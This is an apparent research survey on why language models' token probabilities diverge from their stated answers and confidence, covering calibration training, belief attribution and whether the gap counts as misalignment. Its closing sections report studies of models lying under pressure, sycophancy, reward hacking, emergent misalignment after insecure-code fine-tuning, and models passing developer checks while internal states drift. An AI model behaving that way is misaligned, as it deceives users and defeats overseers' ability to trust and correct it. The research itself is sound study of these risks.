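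A correction that needs no training divides the answer's probability given the question by its probability without any question. On a test of following detailed instructions, this raised Gemma-2-9B's correlation from 0.163 to 0.440. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from how common the texts were. On programming problems, the same correction lowered Gemma 4 31B's correlation from 0.341 to 0.224, but it better separated right programs from wrong ones.

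The researchers' training method, FLORA, makes the corrected generator scores follow the validator. It also uses labelled answers and skips pairs where the validator's ranking contradicts a label. On the programming problems, Gemma 4 31B's correlation reached 0.763, compared with 0.409 after RankAlign. The chance that a right program outscored a wrong one rose from 72.9% to 94.2%, and the validator also became more accurate. For Qwen3.5-9B, however, plain fine-tuning separated right programs from wrong ones best, at 94.1% compared with 88.9% for the better FLORA version, although FLORA's correlation was higher, at 0.685 compared with 0.563. All these tests score fixed sets of answers, and the researchers haven't shown that the model's own most probable answers improve.

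Sometimes a gap closes without any such training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models tested on invented facts learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. More exposure to the facts usually closed the gap, though not in Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so it couldn't be used to detect the gap.

### Two targets for stated confidence

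Researchers can train a model's stated confidence to follow its token probabilities or its accuracy. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) chose token probabilities in *Direct Confidence Alignment*. They took a model's reply to a multiple-choice question, replaced the stated confidence with the probability of the answer's letter, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the edited reply. They didn't check whether the answer was right.

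The average distance between the two measures fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B, but rose from 23.0 to 48.9 in Mistral-7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. Even Gemma's improvement may mean little, because both of its measures were mostly above 90% before training, and the researchers suspect training pushed its stated confidence closer to 100%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, the distance shrank to about 5 points, but Gemma answered only 60.9% of the questions correctly. If both measures stayed above 90%, they were both about 30 points too high despite agreeing closely.

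Copying token probabilities could also discard the extra information that Kumaran and colleagues found behind stated confidence.

Training toward accuracy needs an answer key. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty for badly judged confidence to the usual reward for a right answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

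A right answer given with 70% confidence earns a reward of 0.91, and a wrong one loses 0.49. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the model states p as its confidence. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty, called the Brier score, also has to be bounded. A logarithmic penalty also encourages accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit. Under it, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average reward of −0.31, even if the model stated exactly 30% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0, so the model would get a higher reward by answering badly. With the Brier score, the 30% answer would receive 0.09 on average and remain the better choice.

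*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that its method improved calibration on both familiar and new tasks, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse. Among later methods, *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the probabilities the model assigns to the confidence numbers themselves, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence expressed during the reasoning. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data made calibration worse.

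The benefit carries over only partly to new tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT by taking the most common answer from several replies and averaging the confidence stated for it. The calibration error fell from 0.176 to 0.097 on tasks like those in training and from 0.305 to 0.182 on others. After fine-tuning, the error on unfamiliar tasks was still slightly higher than the error on familiar tasks had been before it.

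Training that changes only a model's stated confidence can widen the gap between that confidence and its token probabilities. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and both its stated confidence and its token probabilities average 95%. If training lowers only the stated confidence to 60%, the two averages will differ by 35 points, but the stated confidence will give users a much better guide to the model's accuracy.

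### Predicting its own behavior

In self-prediction training, the right answer is whatever the model itself would do. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions such as what the second character of their response to a certain prompt would be, then checked the answers by giving them that prompt separately. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on data sets it hadn't trained on. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. This comparison was an early version of the test for privileged self-access that Song and colleagues later applied to grammar.

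The study also compared the predictions with the model's probabilities. If a model writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked to name an animal, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On a test of this kind, training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, although the training examples contained only the most likely answer, not its probability.

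The skill didn't extend to predicting features of longer texts, such as the main character's name in a story the models would write, and the models showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a hint or follow-up question would sway its answer, but GPT-4o was slightly more accurate at predicting this about Llama, at 76.5%.

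Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, had more success with hints. They trained Qwen3-8B to state whether its answer would change if they removed a hint from the question. The training examples described the model's behavior before training, which shifted somewhat as training went on. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behavior 79% of the time on exam questions, 82% on moral judgments and 63% on refusals. This happened only when training also kept the model's behavior close to the original.

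Models may be able to predict some of their own outputs without introspection. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to answer 500 prompts with randomly chosen words. When asked, it could then often predict what its first word would be, without training on such questions. A learned association between the prompt and the word is enough to explain this. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report behaviors they have learned, also leaves open whether the reports come from introspection in the strict sense.

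### Aligning hidden states

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally uses only one fact about each solution, whether its answer is right. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, also used the hidden states. Their method, Hidden-Align, has a model solve the same mathematics problem several times and keeps the correct solutions. It takes each one's final-layer hidden state just before the marker that introduces the answer, and adds a small loss:

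loss = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of correct solutions

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It was already about 0.84 at this position, so the loss strengthens an existing tendency. Average accuracy across eight mathematics tests rose by 3.8, 6.2 and 5.4 percentage points in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. The 4-billion-parameter model solved one competition problem in 26 of 32 attempts, up from 11.

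The researchers also tried aligning other things in that model. These are the averages on four competition tests:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.7% |
| Plus aligned hidden states of correct solutions | 49.7% |
| Plus aligned hidden states of all solutions | 42.6% |
| Plus aligned logits of correct solutions | 42.6% |

Making all the solutions more alike, whether right or wrong, barely helped. Aligning the logits didn't help much either, and the researchers take this as evidence that the useful signal is specific to hidden states. That conclusion may be premature, because the readout calculates the logits directly from the final hidden state and the experiment gave both losses the same weight. Hidden-state alignment worked well at only one of the five weights tested, so logit alignment might need a different weight.

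Hidden-Align makes a model's correct solutions resemble each other. The study shows that this alignment inside the model can improve what it writes. It doesn't show that the method closes the gap between probabilities and answers, because it didn't compare probability scores with answers to direct questions. The tests also covered only mathematics.

### How to tell agreement from accuracy

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat many of these methods as cases of one procedure, training for self-consistency. They favor it but recommend combining it with training on correct answers or other rewards, because a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving only cautious, unhelpful replies. Consistency training can also strengthen a fault that a model already shows consistently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied such training to models with deliberately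 induced faults. The training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, but increased sycophancy.

An invented example with 100 yes-or-no questions shows how the same agreement can hide opposite results:

| | Before training | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both right | 60 | 85 | 65 |
| Only the score right | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the answer right | 10 | 2 | 2 |
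| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Agreement | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy of scores | 80% | 88% | 68% |
| Accuracy of answers | 70% | 87% | 67% |

Researchers can tell the outcomes apart only with an independent answer key. They should count all four combinations of right and wrong before and after training, because a rise in "both wrong" shows shared errors that a correlation would not show. When they compare two measures of confidence, they need the calibration error and AUROC of each measure as well as the distance between the measures. Kim and Kang add that the stated confidence, the token probability and the correctness label must all refer to the same answer. Otherwise researchers could compare a model's confidence in its own answer with the probability of the reference answer.

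Researchers should train a comparison model on the same data without the agreement objective, as in the trivia experiment, where plain fine-tuning produced the better checker. The tests should include new tasks, new wordings and answers the model writes freely, since better scores on a fixed list of answers may not carry over to the answers users see.

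## Is the probability the model's real view and the answer only its surface?

RankAlign makes a model's answers follow its probabilities, and FLORA does the reverse. If one of the two were the model's real view, it would be the obvious one to train towards. None of researchers' common descriptions of the gap fits all the evidence. These descriptions suggest that the probabilities are the real view and the answers are only a surface, but they lead to different predictions.

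### Five descriptions of the gap

Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, or knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Hu and Levy's experiments suggested a similar division in models. Mondal and colleagues describe competence as the information in a model's probabilities for sentences, and performance as how it responds to questions. On this view, judgments based on a model's probabilities should be at least as accurate as its answers. They usually were in 2023, but some large recent models judge grammar more accurately when asked. A defender could reply that distractions such as unusual formatting also affect the probabilities. That may be true, but then competence is distinct from the probabilities, and both probabilities and answers are imperfect measures of it.

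Mondal and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit reasoning. With two fair dice, the most likely total is 7, with a chance of 1/6. If a text describes the roll and stops just before the total, a model should ideally give "7" a probability of 1/6, or at least a higher probability than any other total. This standard treats a token's probability much like a credence, or degree of belief. A model can answer questions about chance well and still write text that favors unlikely outcomes, as happened in many of Mondal and colleagues' tests. They consider the two methods complementary, so they don't dismiss the answers as superficial.

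Pasternak thinks the two methods are more like production and comprehension. A model may use different knowledge to write a sentence than to interpret one in its input, and neither kind has to be the true one. If so, questions should work better than probability scores for sentences that a model would rarely write. His experiment with random stress markers fits this prediction, and he suggests further tests with nonsense, nonstandard dialects, offensive language and plainly false statements. He also considers a less generous reading, in which a model's judgments about grammar are mere factual knowledge, like knowing a chess opening, and only the probabilities reflect its command of the language.

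Kumaran's experiment with withdrawn answers showed that stated confidence adds information beyond the token probabilities, so it isn't only a noisy copy of them. Zhang and colleagues' contrast between "internal" token probabilities and "linguistic" stated confidence suggests that information is lost when the model puts its confidence into words. That may well happen, but the process doesn't seem to start from the token probabilities.

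Hofmann and colleagues distinguish overt stereotypes, which appear in what a model writes when a prompt names a group, from covert ones, which appear in its judgments of people who use the group's dialect. On their account, training against open prejudice should change only the overt stereotypes. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 roughly fits this prediction. However, the study measures both kinds as token probabilities, so the overt stereotypes can't be a surface over the probabilities.

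### A likely sentence and a true claim

Common myths show why a token probability isn't necessarily a belief. A model trained on a lot of English should give "twice" a very high probability, perhaps 0.95, after "Lightning never strikes the same place", because that is how the saying goes. Lightning can in fact strike the same place many times. If a user asks whether the saying is true and the model answers "No", both outputs are right, because the 0.95 reflects what people write, not whether it is true.

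A minimal pair wouldn't solve this. "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" and "Lightning sometimes strikes the same place twice" differ by one word but express different messages, so the frequency of the message doesn't cancel out the way it does in a good grammatical pair.

The model would show a real conflict if it answered "No" but then advised a hiker to shelter under a tree that lightning had already hit, on the grounds that the tree was now safe. The myth that lightning never strikes the same place twice would then be shaping its advice, and assigning a high probability to the proverb is no evidence of that.

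Beliefs are hard to measure in people too. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts an exchange in which a listener objects to a speaker's use of the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replies that people's beliefs may not be consistent either, and that the beliefs researchers find depend on how they ask. So a model whose answers change with the question might still have beliefs.

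### From "Yes" to a degree of belief

A token is a piece of text, while a credence concerns a proposition, something that can be true or false. Researchers therefore need a rule that connects the two, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine three candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks "Did David Fincher direct Fight Club?" The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.12, and unrelated words the remaining 0.13. The three rules give three different credences:

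| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---:|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Additive: all the ways of saying yes | 0.50 + 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Normalised: yes as a share of yes and no | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) | 0.80 |

Keeling and Street reject all three. The simple rule ignores synonyms of "Yes". The additive rule gives the claim 0.60 and its denial 0.15, which add up to 0.75 rather than 1. The normalised rule leaves out "Probably", which also expresses a view about the claim, but there is no obvious way to combine its 0.12 with the 0.50 for "Yes". Rewording the question can also change the probabilities, and the rules give no basis for choosing one wording over another. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that models have credences. Even if models do, the usual measurements may generally get them wrong.

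Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend the normalised rule in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They deliberately leave out hedged replies, because a model should write "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and researchers can check this only if they measure the credence separately. This is a good answer to the objection about "Probably", but it doesn't help with the choice of wording, because their formula always uses the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is the claim.

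All of these rules use the probability of a reply to a question, not the probability of the sentence "David Fincher directed Fight Club". So if token probabilities reveal degrees of belief in this way, they do so through the model's stated answers. Hofweber and colleagues add that their measure covers only "revealed belief" and would not work for a model that had learned to lie.

Credences should also be coherent, which requires the credences in a claim and its denial to add up to one. Suppose the formula gives a claim a credence of 0.7 and its denial 0.5. The Brier score, the squared penalty from confidence training, totals 0.34 if the claim is true and 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever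 the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model that aims at the truth ought to have coherent credences. They don't apply this to base models, because they doubt that base models have beliefs at all.

### When does a state inside a model count as a belief?

A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but people can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake. Hofweber and colleagues argue that, like imaginings, a base model's internal states aren't defective just for being false, because training shapes them only to help predict text. A false picture of the world would serve that purpose better if it predicted the text better. Post-training that rewards truthful replies can give the same states a new purpose, which could make them beliefs. The researchers acknowledge the complication that human raters reward what they believe to be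 true.

If this is correct, a base model has no real view, so its sentence scores can't be one. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, object to this kind of argument because the goal of training doesn't settle how a system reaches it. Evolution favored humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth in some matters as a result. A text predictor could do the same. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that a model trained to predict words can't represent the world.

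Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that models lack them. If they are right, neither a model's answer nor a sentence to which it gives a high probability states a view.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs in the hidden states and judging the candidates by four standards:

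- Accuracy: the state should mostly be right about things the model is in a position to know.
- Coherence: it shouldn't mark both a claim and its denial as true, and rewording a claim shouldn't change the result.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model should draw on the state, in the way people draw on beliefs, when it produces text.

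A state can meet each standard to different degrees. Researchers can test use by changing the state and observing the output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that representation is probably working as a belief.

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it has found what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 30B that told true scientific statements from false ones about 82% of the time. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", probes trained only on positive sentences were right about 40% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that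 correlates with truth in simple positive sentences. A probe could also learn whether most people believe a claim, which nearly matches whether it is true for the settled facts that researchers can label with confidence, but not for myths, which most people believe even though they are false.

Even a probe with accurate results may not reveal the model's own view. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his opinions, and he doesn't act on them.

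Models trained to lie are a harder test. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to contradict their own beliefs, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on token probabilities or hidden states performed much worse on these models than on models that lied because a prompt gave them a reason to. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies), partly because the check had favored beliefs visible in the reasoning. So token probabilities were a poor guide to belief in models whose statements clearly contradicted their beliefs.

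### Six conditions for a preference

Can token probabilities at least reveal what a model prefers? Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks, using a single token such as "A" or "B" as the reply. Economists often describe a choice as the utility of an option plus random noise, and sampling from a language model fits this description exactly:

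total for token i = uᵢ + τ · εᵢ

Here u is the logit, τ is the temperature and ε is noise drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. Choosing the token with the highest total gives the same probabilities as the softmax. But this is true of any logits, including those for the last word of a proverb, so the formula alone doesn't turn a probability into a preference. Buchanan and Foster therefore set six conditions:

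1. Completeness: all the probability goes to the options on offer.
2. Reflexivity: two labels for the same investment are equally probable.
3. Monotonicity: an investment with a higher return and less risk is more probable than one that is worse in both respects.
4. Transitivity: a model that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c.
5. Continuity: as an investment gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through a point of indifference.
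6. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding an option that is worse than both a and b leaves the odds between a and b unchanged.

A softmax gives every token some probability, so it cannot meet the first condition perfectly. The models were perfect or nearly perfect on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, and did worst on reflexivity and independence.

Independence can fail even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose a model favors A over B by 6 to 1, and the odds fall to 2 to 1 when a clearly inferior C is added. The index for independence is 2 / (1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds. Here |D| is ln 3, so the index is 0.5 out of 1, even though the model still prefers A to B. Buchanan and Foster found this general pattern, with fairly stable rankings and unstable strengths of preference. Saying that a model prefers A is therefore safer than saying that it prefers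 A six times as strongly.

All twelve models avoided risk to some extent, and fine-tuning could give an open model a chosen attitude to risk. The study inferred these preferences, too, from replies to a direct question. It supports treating some stated answers as preferences, at least for quick choices about investments, but gives no reason to treat the score of an ordinary sentence as a preference.

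### Many writers and one assistant

The saying about lightning suggests another way to think about the gap. A base model learns from text by many different writers, so to predict the next word it has to allow for who might be writing. On the simulation view, the model imitates speakers, and its probability for a text is an average over the speakers who could have produced the context:

P(text | context) = Σ P(speaker | context) · P(text | speaker, context)

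Suppose there is a 90% chance that "Lightning never strikes the same place" comes from someone repeating the saying, who would continue with "twice" 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it comes from a science writer, who would do so 60% of the time. The probability of "twice" is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.95. A chat template shifts nearly all the weight to one speaker, the assistant, which post-training has shaped to correct myths. The probability therefore reflects what a writer of that text would be likely to say, while the answer reflects what the assistant character would say. A novelist can write a character's lines without agreeing with them, and similarly, neither the probability nor the answer has to be the model's own view.

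Some of the evidence fits this view well. The base version of Llama 3.1 wrote partisan text for different political sides depending on the opening words, and base models generally predict people's choices better than tuned ones. But the view doesn't explain why smaller models so often pick the wrong sentence when asked about grammar. A competent assistant character would get these questions right, so the failure looks like a lack of ability. Another problem is that almost any answer would fit some character, so the view makes a real prediction only if researchers specify the character in advance.

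A model that simulates characters could still have beliefs of its own. To imitate meteorologists well, it needs information about lightning, and it might use the same information when it imitates an assistant or a skeptical farmer. If so, that shared information would be a better candidate for the model's own view than anything a single character writes.

### Scores aren't deeper than answers

Post-training changes probability scores, but it would mostly leave them alone if they were the model's deep view and its answers only the surface. It made sentence scores less accurate in most of the large models that Chen and Jumelet tested, and it concentrated the probabilities for random numbers on a few values. The scores also vary with length, word frequency and exact wording, although a deep view would depend less than answers do on such superficial features.

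Stated answers aren't a deeper measure of a model's view either. Many tuned models abandon a correct answer after a misleading hint, and changing the order of the options can change their choice. Smaller models often assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, even when their answers don't favor it.

Depth makes more sense as a claim about causes. A state is deeper than an output if changing the state changes the output. Kumaran and colleagues showed that swapping hidden states changes a model's stated confidence. A sentence's score seems to have no such effect on answers, since Song and colleagues found no sign that models use it when they answer questions about grammar. Hidden states are therefore deeper than both scores and answers, which are outputs at the same level.

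Asking what each measure predicts is more useful than asking which one is the model's real view. Scores are the natural guide to what a model will write in a similar context, and answers are the natural guide to what it will tell a user who asks. Whether the model will act on a claim, as in the advice to the hiker, has to be tested separately.

### Written reasoning and final answers

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning can disagree with the answer. This differs from a gap between probabilities and answers because both sides are text the model has written. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on images paired with instructions that contained a hidden problem, such as a request about an object that wasn't there. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the problem in 40.9% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 17.7%.

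Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows why it matters to keep the comparisons separate. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Then he tested whether the model would seek extra resources, accept being switched off or modified, and refuse harmful requests. As the harmful share grew, readings of the hidden states shifted steadily, but the model still behaved like one trained only on correct advice even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. Its answers changed only at 90%.

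When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same model's answers also shifted steadily, in line with its hidden states. The reasoning had been about as well aligned as the final answers, so comparing only those two would have revealed nothing wrong. The answers given with reasoning differed from both the hidden states and the answers given without it. Even meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide about half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, although Kaplan is less certain of that estimate.

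## Is the gap a kind of misalignment?

Kaplan's fine-tuned model kept giving well-behaved answers while its hidden states drifted, and many people would call such a model misaligned. Researchers also use "misalignment" for mismatched exam answers, skewed dice and poor predictions of human choices, so whether the gap counts depends first on which meaning they intend.

### Four uses of one word

Papers on the gap use "misalignment" in at least four ways:

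- Two measurements of a model disagree. Wang and colleagues call first-token choices and written answers "severely misaligned" because they often differ. *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) uses "Confidence-Probability Alignment" for the correlation between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities.
- A model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Mondal and colleagues report a "fundamental misalignment" between models' predictions for a die roll and the real chances.
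- A model behaves differently from people. This is what Binz and colleagues mean by "post-training misalignment", and a footnote in their paper separates it from the use in safety research.
- A system fails to pursue what its designers or users intend. This is the safety sense, and the one in which calling the gap misalignment would be a serious charge.

An invented example can separate all four. A user asks a model to call the toss of a fair coin, and it calls heads 80% of the time, as people do when given the same request. When the user asks for the chance of heads, the model answers 50%. Its choices differ by 30 points from both its stated answer and the real odds, but they match human behavior. Whether the model does what the user intends depends on the user. A psychologist who wants to simulate volunteers needs heads 80% of the time, while someone settling a bet needs it 50% of the time.

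A finding that two measurements are misaligned can easily be misreported as a finding that a model is misaligned in the safety sense. Wang and colleagues trace much of their mismatch to conversational openings and refusals, which come from tuning meant to make models follow users' intent. The two measurements disagreed partly because developers had tried to align the models in the safety sense, and a headline about "severely misaligned" models would suggest the opposite.

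Some papers use "alignment" in one sense in their motivation and another in their measurements. *Mind the Gap* introduces its topic with the challenge of making models' tendencies fit human norms, but measures how well a model's stated ranking of values agrees with its choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) also measures consistency, by comparing the principles models state with the decisions they make. A model that stated cruel principles and consistently followed them would do very well on such a comparison.

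Post-training misalignment grows in newer models, but some of it may be what developers want, because the human choices in Binz and colleagues' data include errors that a good assistant should avoid. A reader who misses their footnote could find the growth alarming.

### Trying to do what people want

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. His definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its employer prefers them to oranges is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the employer wanted. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a typical bad case as a system that works against what humanity wants, perhaps because it wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips.

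By this definition, a model that picks the wrong sentence because it can't handle the question is no more misaligned than the assistant with the apples. But, as Christiano acknowledges, it is hard to say what "trying" means for a language model. He warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective alone. Evolution optimized humans for reproduction, but people don't generally try to have as many children as possible. He also doubts that the question makes much sense for systems with very limited abilities.

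*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers intend. Inner alignment concerns mesa-optimizers, which are models that themselves search for whatever scores highly on some internal objective. A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if its internal objective matches the training objective.

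Part of the gap looks like an outer alignment problem. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and some people write prejudiced text. A base model that gives a prejudiced sentence a high probability may therefore be scoring well on its training objective, even though developers don't want an assistant to say that sentence.

Calling the gap inner misalignment is a much stronger claim, because inner misalignment requires a model with an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A model's outputs can likewise fit an objective that the model isn't pursuing, so a disagreement between its token probabilities and its stated answers doesn't show that it has a hidden goal.

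Their toy maze example still helps in thinking about the gap. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward, so the agent may learn either one. If it learns to go to red things, it may head for other red objects when the doors are blue. The researchers call this pseudo-alignment.

Feedback training could leave a similar ambiguity if every prompt about prejudice named a group, because treating people equally would earn the same reward as speaking well of any group named. A prompt that uses a dialect without naming its speakers would then be like the maze with blue doors, a case where the two behaviors could differ. Strictly speaking, pseudo-alignment applies only to mesa-optimizers, but other models can also generalize wrongly from their training.

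### Saying what one believes

The gap could also be a form of dishonesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest AI system as one that makes only statements it believes:

honest = for every statement S, if the system states S, it believes S

The condition works in only one direction, so an honest system doesn't have to state everything it believes. *Truthful AI* also describes a broader ideal that includes not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of one's knowledge, but calls it too vague for a precise standard.

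To show that a model is dishonest in this sense, researchers need evidence of what it believes, and a high probability for a sentence isn't enough, as the saying about lightning shows. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use the model's answers instead of probabilities. They ask about a fact three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They then give the model a task in which a falsehood would be useful. The model lies if it makes a definite statement that contradicts its belief, but an evasive reply doesn't count.

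Among ten models from early 2025 or earlier, all since replaced, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Honesty and skill need separate measures because, across 27 models in the study, training compute correlated positively with the accuracy of a model's beliefs (0.87) but negatively with its honesty (−0.60).

Both sides of this comparison are stated answers, so the size of the gap between a model's scores and its answers doesn't determine how often the model lies by this measure. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires an intent to make someone believe the falsehood. They build that intent into the scenarios and don't test for it separately.

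*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction between dishonesty, where a system contradicts what it takes to be true, and incompetence, where it is wrong. It notes that honesty has no workable definition when researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true. Researchers can't tell this for most of the gaps measured so far.

### Why a gap could be a safety problem

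Probability scores affect what a model does even when nobody asks it a question. They determine the words it writes, and a program can use them to rank job applicants or search results without having the model write anything. A test made up only of direct questions doesn't cover these uses.

If the most probable next word names the wrong condition, it will remain the most probable at any temperature. The model may then give that diagnosis and invent reasons for it, as it did for Sam. Mondal and colleagues warn that skewed probabilities could lead models to diagnose rare conditions too often, and a multiple-choice exam on the same statistics might not reveal the problem.

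Training may also teach a model to pass the tests that developers use. If developers check only how a model answers questions about prejudice, they will reward any change that improves those answers, even one that changes nothing else. *Truthful AI* raises a similar worry about honesty. If a system could earn more reward by lying freely, it would have an incentive to get around checks on its honesty during training, and could become harder to interpret as a result.

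A trait that training has merely suppressed could come back in a different context. The best evidence on this comes from models that researchers have made misaligned on purpose.

### A log-probability margin

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course. Researchers call this spread from narrow training "emergent misalignment."

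Misalignment may be detectable in a model's hidden states before it appears in its written answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. Their answers became misaligned only once the share of incorrect data reached a threshold between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject, but a hidden-state feature that the paper links to a misaligned persona was already active at 5%.

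Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looks for early signs in the probability scores instead. For each of many questions unrelated to the training data, Nadaf takes two answers of similar length, one that a judge model has rated misaligned and one that it has rated aligned. The measure is the average difference between their log probabilities:

margin = average over questions of [log P(misaligned answer | question) − log P(aligned answer | question)]

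Suppose fine-tuning raises the log probability of a misaligned answer from −80 to −70 and the aligned answer's from −50 to −48. The margin goes from −30 to −22. The misaligned answer is now about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as probable as before, but the aligned answer is still more than three billion times (e²²) as probable as the misaligned one, so a user would probably see no difference.

Nadaf used this measure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. The judged answers didn't show the expected difference. Of 400 answers per model, 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

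The margin did show a difference, starting at the first training step. Nadaf calculated how strongly that step would push each question's margin towards the misaligned answer. The insecure code pushed harder than the educational code in 69% of 75 groups of questions, though the average difference was only about 7% of the push the two shared. The size of the first push also predicted how far a group's margin would move over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of nearly 0.8. The educational code raised the margin too, so most of this correlation reflects how easily the margin moves on some questions, whatever the training data.

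A rising margin is weak evidence of misalignment without a control, because ordinary chat data raised the margin more than insecure code did, relative to the size of the step. In another experiment, Nadaf trained models on bad data from four subjects or on the same amount of harmless data. The log probability of the misaligned answers rose by 128.2 with the bad data and by 115.2 with the harmless data. The judge rated 26.9% of the written answers misaligned after the bad data and only 1.0% after the harmless data, so in this experiment the difference was much clearer in the written answers than in the log probabilities.

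The two halves of the margin can also support different conclusions. Nadaf compared a model trained on all four subjects together with one made by adding up the weight changes from four separate trainings. Training on them together raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than adding the weight changes did, but it raised the log probability of aligned answers by even more, so its full margin was 9.2 lower. A study that reports only one of these figures could mislead readers.

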